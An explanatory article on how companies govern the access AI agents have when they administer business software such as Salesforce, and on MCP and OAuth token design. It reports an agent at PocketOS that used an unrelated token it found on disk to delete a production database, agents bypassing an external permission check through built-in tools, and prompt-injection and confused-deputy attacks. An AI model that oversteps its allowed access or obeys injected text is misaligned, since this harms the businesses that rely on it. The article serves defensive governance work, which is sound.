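# Access control and governance for AI agents that administer enterprise software

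## How an AI agent comes to administer business software

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to search documents, summarise messages and draft emails. Some now also let them administer business software by changing who may log in, what a customer record contains, which approvals a purchase needs and which servers run. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which of these changes an agent can make and on whose authority. Governance is the organisational process that settles who grants the access, who approves a change and what record is kept of it.

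Most of the ideas behind access control and governance for AI agents are decades older than language models. Administrators have always held dangerous permissions, and companies have long had ways of limiting the risk. But an agent can turn one loosely worded instruction into a series of privileged operations that nobody wrote down beforehand.

### What administrators do

Salesforce stores a company's customer records and tracks its sales. Its administrators add and remove data fields, build automations and decide which staff can see or edit what. ServiceNow handles internal requests, such as a laptop order or an outage report, and its administrators design the forms, the routing and the access rules. In Microsoft 365, the email and document suite, administrators create accounts, reset sign-in methods and choose whether staff may share files with outsiders. On a cloud platform such as Amazon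 Web Services, which rents out computing capacity, administrators create and delete servers, databases and networks. In all of these systems, an administrative action changes how the system works or who may use it.

A salesperson who mistypes a phone number damages one record, but an administrator who makes the phone number required and gives it a faulty format rule stops every salesperson from saving records and probably breaks the overnight import too.

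An administrator can switch most settings back, but the effects of a change may remain. If outsiders had access to shared files for an afternoon, removing that access does not recall the copies they took. Deleting a data field removes its value from every record at once. Salesforce lets administrators restore a deleted custom field for 15 days, after which the data is gone. If they restore the field, someone still has to put it back on the screens where it used to appear.

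An account that can change permissions may be able to give itself more of them. On Amazon's cloud, for example, an account with the right to attach permission policies to accounts can attach the full-administrator policy to its own, unless another rule blocks it. A list of the account's current permissions therefore understates the access it could gain, sometimes by a lot.

### The Legacy Tier request

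In this invented example, a company keeps its customer records in Salesforce. Each record still has a Legacy Tier field from a loyalty scheme the company ran years ago. The company's administrator types one sentence to an agent: "Remove the unused Legacy Tier field from customer records and let sales operations edit discount limits." Sales operations is the back-office team that maintains price lists and quotas. A discount limit is the largest percentage a salesperson may take off a price without a manager's approval.

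The request involves three tasks. The first is to find out what depends on the field, because the administrator may be wrong that it is unused. The agent can search the reports, automations, screens and code inside Salesforce for references. But that search can miss programs outside Salesforce, such as a nightly billing export that reads Legacy Tier and would fail, or send blank values without warning, the night after the deletion.

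The agent then carries out the deletion and changes the permissions. The administrator's sentence leaves open how broad the new permissions should be. If the discount limits are in an ordinary field, the agent can give the sales operations team the right to edit only that field. But if the company keeps them in a settings table that only people with a general right to customise Salesforce can edit, the quickest solution would be to give the whole team that general right. Either change would fit the administrator's sentence and let the team edit discount limits.

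### One tool call, from request to result

Programs use Salesforce through an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that one program makes available to others. Each request to an API usually includes a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password and ties the request to an account. Anyone who obtains the token can typically use it. A tool call is one request from an agent to a program that names an operation and its parameters.

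Agents increasingly make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by other software. The AI company Anthropic developed MCP, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. Before MCP, connecting an agent to Jira and Google Drive meant building and maintaining a separate integration for each, as Salesforce consultant Tom Bassett explains in *Salesforce Admin’s Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

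In a developer post of June 2025, Salesforce divided the arrangement into a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application in which the person types. The client runs inside the host and handles the connection. The server sits in front of the target system and offers tools, along with data and reusable prompts. For the dependency lookup in the Legacy Tier request, the sequence runs roughly like this:

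1. The client fetches a list of tools from each connected server. The host gives the language model that list, with a description of each tool, together with the administrator's sentence.
2. The model produces text in a fixed format that names one tool and fills in its parameters, here a search for references to Legacy Tier. The model has no connection to Salesforce of its own, so this text is its whole contribution.
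3. The host may pause and show the call to the administrator. If it does not, or if she agrees, the client sends the call to the server.
4. The server translates the call into one or more API requests and attaches a token.
5. Salesforce identifies the account behind the token, checks whether that account has the right to perform the operation, and runs or refuses it.
6. The result returns through the server and the client. The host adds it to the text the model works from, and the model produces either another tool call or an answer.

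The full request takes several passes through this loop, and the permission check in step 5 is the same each time. It covers the account and the operation, but not the reason for the operation. The check therefore allows both a deletion that the administrator wanted and one that came from the model misreading her, because both arrive with a valid token from an account with the right to delete fields.

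Step 6 has a different weakness. The model receives the search results in the same stream of text as the administrator's instructions, and the results may include text written by almost anyone. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Suppose a stranger writes in the comments box of the company's web enquiry form that the clean-up also requires a new administrator account for a certain address. The comment is saved in a customer record, and if the agent opens that record while looking for uses of Legacy Tier, it may act on the comment. Step 1 can also be attacked, through tool poisoning. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), a data-platform vendor's account of the risks, describes this as malicious servers steering agents with forged tool descriptions.

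An agent in this position is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its authority. The textbook case is a compiler that has permission to write to a protected accounting file. A user without that permission names the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the accounts. Here, the stranger with the web form has no rights in Salesforce, but the agent has whatever rights came with its token. Prompt injection makes the attack easier than it was with the compiler, because the attacker only needs to put a plausible sentence where the agent will read it.

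### The rules companies already have

Least privilege means giving an actor only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. For the Legacy Tier request, that would be the right to read configuration, delete one named field and change one named permission. These rights would expire when the job ended. An administrator's ordinary account grants far more access than this. Companies mostly accept that for human administrators, because their job is broad and a person who opens the wrong screen usually notices.

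Two methods of deciding access are common. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to people, so that everyone in the role "sales operations" can edit price lists. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the person, the object, the action and the circumstances. A rule might let sales operations staff edit discount limits for their own region, during working hours, up to 20 per cent. Roles are easier to understand and audit, but attributes allow much finer distinctions. A rule can use only the facts available when the system makes the decision. If an agent's request arrives with only the administrator's token, no rule can treat the agent differently from the administrator.

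Segregation of duties is the rule that whoever requests or makes a sensitive change may not also approve it. The rule applies to the Legacy Tier request in two places. One person asks for a deletion and a permission change, and the agent carries out both in her name, so nobody else has agreed to either. And if sales operations staff also approve individual discounts, the new permission lets them raise the limit on the discounts they approve. Salesforce would not block the change, because the conflict comes from how the company divides its work.

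### Four ways in

In a direct integration, the agent calls the target system with its own credential or its user's, with no separate control point between them. The administrator creates a token and pastes it into the agent's configuration, and the agent can then call the API. An MCP server that a developer runs on a laptop is also a direct integration, since MCP standardises how agents and tools communicate and such a server may only pass calls along. For the Legacy Tier request, only the token's permissions and any confirmation the host requests can stop the model's output from causing the deletion. An agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS over a connection of this kind.

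Software vendors also host MCP servers themselves. Salesforce's were still in a pilot in June 2025, with no price set. Bassett now lists a range of them, and Salesforce has divided the ones for records by what they allow, which gives administrators a coarse control. One server can only read records, another can read, create and edit but not delete, a third can read and delete but not create or edit, and a fourth can do all of these. An administrator can rule out a good deal of harm by connecting an agent to the read-only server.

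The division helps less with administrative actions. Deleting Legacy Tier changes the structure of the records rather than removing a record, and other servers handle structural changes. Bassett describes one that generates and acts on metadata, the definitions of fields, screens and rules that make up a Salesforce configuration. Another, Headless 360, can query and update records, manage users, deploy code that runs when a record changes, and manage stored logins to other systems. An agent connected to it could do much of an administrator's job.

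Bassett counts security among the protocol's built-in features because the user must explicitly approve each connection, through a standard called OAuth, and the agent then inherits the user's level of access. This is a real protection when the user is a salesperson, because the agent is held to the salesperson's limits. When the user is an administrator, the agent can access almost everything, and she approves the connection only once, when she makes it, before anyone knows what she will ask the agent to do.

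The remaining two routes use an intermediary layer, which is any component between the agent and the target system that can check, alter, delay, refuse or record an action. A gateway receives each tool call and forwards or refuses it according to the company's policy, so it could allow the dependency lookup and block the deletion. In a change pipeline, the agent proposes a configuration change, which people or programs test and review before a separate process applies it. The agent therefore never needs permission to delete Legacy Tier, only to propose the deletion.

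Some products fit more than one of these categories. In its June 2025 post, Salesforce also announced a central registry where administrators would control which tools its own Agentforce agents could reach, with rate limits and access policies. The registry would act as a gateway, but the vendor of the target system would provide it. A company can also combine the routes, for instance by putting its own gateway in front of a vendor's hosted server.

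### Why people connect agents directly

The direct route is quick, and the person who takes it benefits the same day. Bassett says the appeal for administrators is less switching between tabs, less copying between systems, and no waiting for a developer to build an integration. He adds that administrators who do not keep up "will be left behind".

Cost also favours connecting an agent directly to Salesforce's hosted MCP servers, at least for now. Basic MCP access comes with Enterprise Edition and above, without an extra AI licence. Salesforce does not yet meter the reading, creating, editing and deleting of records through these servers, although it has promised 30 days' notice before it starts. A company that uses a gateway or a pipeline has to choose and install it before the first request goes through, and then maintain it.

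The risks of connecting an agent fall on other people and appear later, if at all. Snowflake gives the example of developers who start an MCP server on their own machines to link a coding assistant to a database. The connection works at once and everybody sees the gain, but the security team has no inventory of the servers running, the tokens they hold or the systems they reach. Tokens sit in local configuration files, and the access granted at setup is rarely reviewed. Snowflake has a commercial interest in warning about this, but the same thing happened with earlier software that staff installed without asking, and it would be strange if agents were different.

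### How fast the traffic is growing

Several software companies now report agent activity to their investors. Olivier Pomel, chief executive of Datadog, whose software monitors servers and applications, told analysts on 6 August 2026 that MCP tool calls had again quadrupled from the previous quarter, to more than 22 times their level in the fourth quarter of 2025 (*FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts*, 2026). Salesforce (2026) reported on 2 December that weekly calls to its MCP servers had grown more than sixfold in the quarter that ended on 31 October.

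Atlassian (2026), which makes the project tracker Jira and the documentation tool Confluence, counts users instead. Its MCP server and a related command-line tool together passed one million monthly active users in the quarter to 30 June, more than double the previous quarter's figure. In Benzinga's *Atlassian Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, which covers the following quarter, chief executive Mike Cannon-Brookes says that people and agents now collaborate on the platform more than 10 million times a month, twice the level of six months earlier. ServiceNow (2026) reported that its customers' use of agentic AI in production from January to September was up more than 13-fold year on year. That figure measures use of agentic AI in general, not MCP calls in particular.

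Each company chose what to count, and Datadog and Salesforce give multiples without the starting figure, which may have been small. More importantly, a call that looks up a support ticket counts the same as one that deletes a field. The closest thing to a separate count of changes comes second-hand from Snowflake, which attributes to the design-software company Figma a 75 per cent rise in MCP write usage in a single quarter, and writing to a design file is very different from altering permissions. None of these figures shows how many administrative actions agents perform, which is the number a security team would most want. The totals do bear on one possible control, which is having people check agents' administrative calls. If the administrative share of Salesforce's MCP calls held steady, there were more than six times as many to check each week at the end of October as three months before,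 and the number of reviewers seems unlikely to have grown that much.

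## Whose identity and credentials the agent uses

Salesforce runs or refuses a tool call based on the account behind the token, so the choice of account determines much of what an agent can do. In the Legacy Tier request, the agent could use the administrator's account, an account that several programs share, or an account that only it uses. It could also use a token that identifies both the administrator and the agent.

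### Four arrangements

An agent that acts as the user calls Salesforce with a token that identifies the administrator. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The nightly billing export probably logs in with one, and companies often let several programs share one account. An agent with its own identity has its own credentials, permissions and entry in the company's directory, which is the database of accounts. A combined token identifies both the administrator, whose authority is being used, and the agent using it.

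| Arrangement | What the target system receives | How the company revokes access | With no user present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts as the user | The user's name, with her permissions | Cancel the agent's token, or disable the user's account and lock her out too | The agent works until its token expires, or longer if it can renew the token |
| Shared service account | The account's name, whichever program is calling | Replace the credential, which cuts off every program that uses it | The agent works as usual |
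| Agent's own identity | The agent's name, with its own permissions | Disable the agent alone | The agent works as usual |
| Token naming both | The user's name and the agent's | Disable the agent or withdraw the user's consent | The agent relies on consent the user gave earlier, or falls back on its own identity |

The worst way to let an agent act as the user is to give it the user's password or a permanent API key. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own credentials. An API key does not prove who is calling, so a stranger who finds it in a configuration file has the same access as the agent. With a shared password, the agent's calls also look exactly like the user's. If an administrator denies deleting a field, the company may be unable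 to show whether she or the agent did it. Fisher and Galluzzo have a similar objection to agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's local account.

A shared service account keeps working overnight and after the administrator leaves the company. But it needs every permission required by any program that uses it, and it hides who asked for a change. Suppose the whole sales department can send requests to an agent whose service account has administrator rights. The agent can then become a confused deputy even without prompt injection, because a salesperson who isn't allowed to delete fields can ask it to delete the Legacy Tier field, and Salesforce will allow the deletion based on the service account's rights.

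Giving the agent its own identity lets the company recognise the agent's calls and disable the agent without affecting anyone else. The salesperson's deletion request would still go through if the agent takes requests from many people and has permission to delete. Salesforce would receive the agent's name but no information about the salesperson.

Separate identities also need upkeep, because each new agent identity is another account that somebody has to remember to remove. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1, and their glossary gives ratios as high as 144 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on what is counted, since machine identities include API tokens and service accounts as well as agents.

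### A token that names two parties

The combined token has a standard format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, added it to OAuth in January 2020 with OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, or RFC 8693. A program sends an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, one token for the user and another for itself. The authorization server returns a new token made up of claims, which are labelled pieces of information. The `sub` claim names the user, or subject, and the `act` claim names the actor. For the Legacy Tier request, the relevant part might look like this:

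`{ "sub": "administrator", "act": { "sub": "crm-cleanup-agent" } }`

Without the `act` claim, the token would name only the administrator, and the agent would be impersonating her. RFC 8693 allows impersonation as well as delegation, in which the token names both the administrator and the agent.

Claims can also record a chain of delegation. If the clean-up agent hands part of the job to another agent, the new agent's name goes in the outer `act` claim and the clean-up agent's name goes in a nested one. Under RFC 8693, the target system must base its access decision on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as history only. A company that wanted to refuse any deletion originating with a particular agent would therefore need another mechanism.

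The `act` claim helps only if the target system reads it. A system that checks only `sub` will treat the agent as the administrator. The standard also does not specify whether the agent should get all of the administrator's permissions or only those the agent also has.

### How the administrator lends the agent a token

An agent can act as an administrator without holding her password. The usual method is OAuth's authorization-code flow, which *Authorization* (2026), from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), sets out for servers that clients reach over the web. The administrator's client first calls the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the request and returns the address of a document listing the authorization servers it trusts. The client opens her browser at one of these, where she signs in and agrees to the access. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the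 client with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

An attacker may be able to intercept the authorization code as it passes through the browser. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) prevents the attacker from redeeming a stolen code. Before opening the browser, the client picks a long random string *v* and sends the authorization server only *c* = SHA-256(*v*). SHA-256 is a hash function, so recovering *v* from *c* is infeasible. When the client redeems the code, it also sends *v*. The authorization server computes SHA-256(*v*) and issues the token only if the result equals *c*. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to refuse to continue if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE.

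PKCE protects the authorization code, but anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. Audience binding limits where the token works. The client names the MCP server in the `resource` parameter, both when it requests the code and when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server ties the token to that MCP server, and every other MCP server must reject it.

Suppose the administrator also connects her agent to a badly run calendar server, and an attacker steals the token she uses there. If the calendar and Salesforce servers trusted the same authorization server and neither checked the token's audience, the attacker could use the calendar token at Salesforce. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this as the default outcome when tokens are not bound to an audience, rather than an exotic attack. For the same reason, an MCP server may not forward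 the client's token to the API behind it and must obtain a separate one. Binding works only if the authorization server supports the `resource` parameter, which the client must send either way.

The current version of these rules dates from 28 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that the new MCP specification was live. Much of what the specification requires is older. According to WorkOS (2026), which sells identity software, the `resource` parameter has been required since June 2025, but many implementations still omit it. Dissanayaka dates mandatory PKCE with SHA-256 to November 2025.

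The main addition is a check on which authorization server issued the code. A client may deal with dozens of these servers, and an attacker who controls one can try to make the client send it a code issued by another. The client must now record which server it is dealing with before it opens the browser, and compare that record with the issuer's name in the response. If the server has advertised that it supplies its name but does not, the client must reject the response. If the server neither advertises nor supplies its name, the client continues, so the attack remains possible with servers that do not yet supply their names. The specification's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

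The July revision also changed how client applications identify themselves. Clients used to register automatically with each authorization server, but that method is now deprecated in favour of using a web address as the client's identifier. The authorization server looks up a description of the application at that address. As Dissanayaka points out, this identifies the client but does not authenticate a specific running agent. Two agents in the same application may therefore look alike, and the core MCP rules do not build on RFC 8693, which defines the `act` claim. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* counts six authorization changes and finds no new security idea in any of them. That vendor's assessment seems fair, and it is good news for companies that had already followed good practice.

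A larger gap is that authorization remains optional in MCP. Web-based servers that support it should follow MCP's authorization rules, but a server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the client should not follow them. It takes its credentials from its environment instead, which in practice often means a key in a local file. Many of the servers developers start on their laptops work this way, and neither PKCE nor audience binding protects such a key.

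### Consent given once

Dissanayaka writes that the agent may still rely on the administrator's one approval hundreds of calls later, in ways the administrator never specifically pictured. The specification recommends short-lived access tokens, but an authorization server can also issue a refresh token that lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking her again. If the client runs on a server, the agent can keep working after she closes her laptop, and the target system will still receive her name.

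Step-up authorization lets users consent in stages. The client can start with a token that carries only a few scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. When the agent attempts something the token does not cover, the MCP server rejects the request and lists the missing scopes, and the client requests a token with more scopes from the authorization server. In the Legacy Tier request, the agent might search for references with a read-only token and need fresh consent before the deletion. But the client requests the old scopes together with the new ones, so the token tends to accumulate permissions as the job goes on. Dissanayaka also warns against reflexively approving a request because an agent made it.

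### From company sign-on to access token

Under the authorization-code flow, each employee has to approve each server. AI Beat (2026) gives the example of an engineering organisation with 500 people and 12 MCP connectors, which comes to 6,000 consents. At a minute each, these would take 100 hours of staff time in total but only 12 minutes per person. The time is probably a smaller problem than having the grants spread across 12 systems, because when someone leaves, the company has to find and revoke up to 12 of them. Adding a thirteenth server would also require 500 more consents.

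Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an MCP extension that became stable on 18 June 2026, moves the approval to the company's identity provider. This is the system through which staff sign in to their work software, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. An administrator approves each server once for the relevant groups of staff. In the example, 12 approvals could replace the 6,000 consents, or somewhat more if different groups need different rules. In Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the exchange runs as follows:

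1. The client sends the employee's browser to the identity provider. She signs in as she would for any work application, and the browser returns to the client with a code.
2. The client exchanges the code for an ID token, a signed statement of who she is, and stores it.
3. When the client needs a particular MCP server, it sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for an identity assertion. The technical name is Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a format that lets the recipient check the signature on the contents.
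4. The identity provider checks the company's policy, including the employee's groups and role. It then issues the assertion or returns an error.
5. The client presents the assertion to the MCP server's authorization server, which checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. It also matches the employee to an account in its own system.
6. The authorization server issues an access token, and the client attaches it to each call to the MCP server.

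The employee takes part only in the first step and sees no consent screen for the server. The software vendor still issues the access token. Atlassian, for instance, validates the assertion and then creates its own tokens with its own scopes.

According to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise*, EMA controls who may connect a client to a server and at what scope, but does not inspect the traffic after that. For the Legacy Tier request, the identity provider could let only administrators connect to a server that changes Salesforce's structure. It plays no part in the calls that follow, so it could not detect whether the agent looked up a field or deleted it. A company therefore still needs its own way to decide which individual actions to allow.

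Central approval also removes a small manual step that may have been useful. Previously, an employee who didn't want an agent to have access to her project tracker could choose not to connect it. Under EMA, the servers her company has approved for her connect the first time she signs in. Her agent may therefore have more access than she realises, particularly if she is an administrator.

The extension makes revocation much better. Its documentation describes revocation at the identity provider as taking effect immediately across all clients, which should be true for new assertions. But an access token already issued in the last step would normally keep working until it expired, unless the MCP server's authorization server revoked it too. If tokens last an hour, a company that dismisses an administrator should allow for up to an hour of continued access.

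For now, EMA covers few of the systems where administrative mistakes do the most damage. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) team's announcement, Okta is the first supported identity provider, and the supported clients are Anthropic's Claude products and the code editor Visual Studio Code. The supported servers are from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, with Slack and others to follow. Salesforce, ServiceNow and the large cloud platforms are not on the list. Atlassian described its support as a private beta. The identity assertion that EMA relies on is still an IETF draft. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards body, included EMA in a planned test of whether different vendors' MCP products work together.

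### Salesforce's named users

Salesforce allows only one of the four arrangements on its hosted MCP servers. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, every tool call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. The agent has the same limits on objects, fields and records as that user, and the audit trail shows the user's name. Salesforce accepts only the authorization-code flow, with PKCE, and rules out service accounts and logins by programs. Administrators must switch on the servers and register each client application, and they can restrict an application to particular groups of users.

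This works well for a salesperson. If her agent reads a malicious comment with instructions to create an administrator account, the attempt fails because she has no right to create one. She also can't get a field deleted by asking an agent with a more powerful account, at least through these servers.

The administrator's agent passes the same checks. If she has connected it to a server that manages users and it acts on the malicious comment, it can probably create the attacker's account. Salesforce would attribute the new account to her, although it also marks the calls as MCP traffic in its API logs.

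Salesforce also describes the arrangement as allowing "no autonomous operation outside of user context". That wording leaves open autonomous operation within a user's context. A browser sign-in shows that a person was present when the connection began, but not that they asked for a particular call or were watching when the agent made it.

Companies can also get around the rule. One could create an ordinary user called "CRM agent", have somebody sign in as that user, and route everyone's requests through the connection. Salesforce would record a named user, but that user would in effect be a shared service account. A company that wants an agent to run unattended could instead build its own MCP server on Salesforce's ordinary API, which does accept logins by programs, but it would lose the protections of the hosted servers.

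An administrator can also reduce the risk by keeping a second account for agent work, with only the permissions that such work usually needs, and connecting the agent through it. She would have to switch accounts now and then, and the company might have to pay for another licence. But the agent would inherit far fewer permissions, and the separate account name would show which changes came through the agent.

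### When the system gets the user wrong

An agent that inherits a user's permissions is safe only if the system reliably checks who the user is. On 12 January 2026, ServiceNow disclosed a flaw in that check affecting its Now Assist AI Agents application and its Virtual Agent API, which outside programs use to reach ServiceNow's chat assistant. CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

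AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, traces it to two weaknesses. ServiceNow used one fixed secret across the whole platform, so having the secret did not show who was calling. The step that linked a caller to a ServiceNow account also trusted an email address, which is hardly confidential. Together, these weaknesses let an attacker bypass single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports that an attacker could then trigger agent actions under other people's identities, including those of administrators.

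ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, more than two months before the disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but AppOmni sells security for this kind of software and bases the claim on what an attacker could have done.

Tighter permissions for ordinary staff would not have helped much, because an attacker could impersonate an administrator. Once ServiceNow had accepted the wrong identity, its later permission checks would have used the impersonated person's permissions. A separate limit on the agent could have reduced the damage by blocking certain actions regardless of who appeared to request them.

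EMA also has to match people to existing accounts, and its documentation allows matching by email address for accounts that predate EMA. The identity provider signs the assertion containing the address for a particular recipient, so a stranger cannot simply supply an address. But if a company gives a departed administrator's address to a new employee, an email match could connect the new employee to the old account. The documentation recommends a stable subject identifier as the main key and email only as a fallback, which should prevent most such errors.

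### Agents with identities of their own

In contrast to Salesforce's arrangement, Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The administrator would still be accountable for the Legacy Tier deletion, but the target system could distinguish her agent from her. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance involving the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

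Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, introduced as a preview in May 2025, gives agents their own entries in Entra, the directory where companies that use Microsoft 365 keep their staff accounts. An agent can act for a signed-in user or, when no user is present, under its own identity with permissions an administrator has granted it. The company can also record a human sponsor who is responsible for the agent.

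This suits unattended work better than Salesforce's rule because nobody has to lend the agent a personal account to run an overnight job. But an identity in Microsoft's directory works only in systems that accept it. If the same agent connects to a hosted Salesforce MCP server, it must still connect as a named Salesforce user. A company could therefore keep a careful register of its agents and still find the deletion recorded in Salesforce under only the administrator's name.

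NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, may eventually show how to combine these pieces. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed this in February. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents and how to limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that also mentions a planned demonstration project.

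Progress has been slow since then. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as potential. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.) The NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but it was still seeking views on the project's scope and whether a demonstration was the right output.

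Fisher and Galluzzo think companies can act now. They write that short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience are already available, as is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that ties a token to a cryptographic key. A thief who copied a token protected this way from a log file could not use it without the key.

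## Which actions the agent is permitted to take

Binding a token to a key keeps a thief from using the token but does not limit what the rightful holder can do with it. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a token it had found on disk. The token was genuine, and it allowed far more than the agent's task required.

### The PocketOS deletion

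PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud platform. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X on 25 April, the day after the deletion, and gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells it at length. Crane says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.

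The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a unit of storage. It had no permission to do so, but it found another token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. The newest backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental shops had no record of the customers who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the shops rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

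Railway agrees on the central facts. In the company's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The details about the staging task and the credential mismatch come only from Crane. Tom's Hardware had found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

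The agent's reason for the deletion is even less certain. When Crane asked about it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, unless the user asked for them. Crane says this matches Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's project rules. If so, the agent had written instructions against much milder actions than this deletion.

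PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove custom web domains, and that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available. An account token covers everything a customer has, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. Outside applications can also use OAuth, with finer permissions. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

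Both may be partly right. Railway's token types differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab does not mention one that allows only domain changes. If PocketOS needed the token for its live site, even a token limited to the production environment might have let the agent delete the production database.

Crane also thought the backups were gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. Early coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), therefore described months of lost data. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. That figure excludes more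 than 30 hours during which, by Crane's account, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway says it keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The data was recovered, but Railway is the only source for the claim about off-site backups.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*), so customers can undo those deletions too. It also delays the deletion of backups and has promised to make token scopes clearer. The delay would probably have limited the PocketOS deletion to a short outage. But it does not reduce a token's rights or protect against actions such as sending customer data to an outsider.

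Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the agent can call only predefined tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong object, so Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue" with this setup.

### Effective permission

An agent's effective permission is what it can in fact do after every limit on the user, the agent, the task and the target system has taken effect. For a single credential, it is the intersection of four sets of actions:

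*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *S*

*U* contains the actions the user may take, and *A* contains those the company allows this agent to take for anyone. *T* contains the actions the current task needs. *S* contains the actions the target system will carry out through the connection in use. An action has to be in all four sets. For the Legacy Tier request, the sets might look like this:

| Action | *U*: administrator | *A*: agent | *T*: task | *S*: system | Result |
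|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for uses of Legacy Tier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete Legacy Tier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Let sales operations edit the discount-limit field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete a different field | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Let sales operations customise all of Salesforce | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Create an administrator account | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
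| Delete a customer record | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |

If a salesperson sends the same request, *U* contains neither the deletion nor the permission change, so the agent can do neither, whatever permissions its own account has. This prevents the agent from becoming a confused deputy for the salesperson. If the agent inherits the administrator's permissions, only *U* and *S* apply. The agent could then delete a different field, give sales operations the general right to customise Salesforce, or create the administrator account requested in the stranger's comment.

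*T*, the set of actions permitted for a request, is the hardest set to define because someone has to derive it from an ordinary sentence. For example, "Let sales operations edit discount limits" does not specify a field or a settings table. A person could list the permitted actions for each request, but that would remove much of the convenience of using an agent.

The formula covers one credential. If the agent can use several, it can do anything that at least one of them allows. At PocketOS, the credential for the staging task did not allow the deletion, but the token on disk did. Spare tools can also give the agent more access than intended. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested two agent programs that could send calls through an external permission check but still had their own built-in command-line, file and web tools. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never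 used the external check. A company should therefore remove spare tokens and tools before it spends much time on detailed rules.

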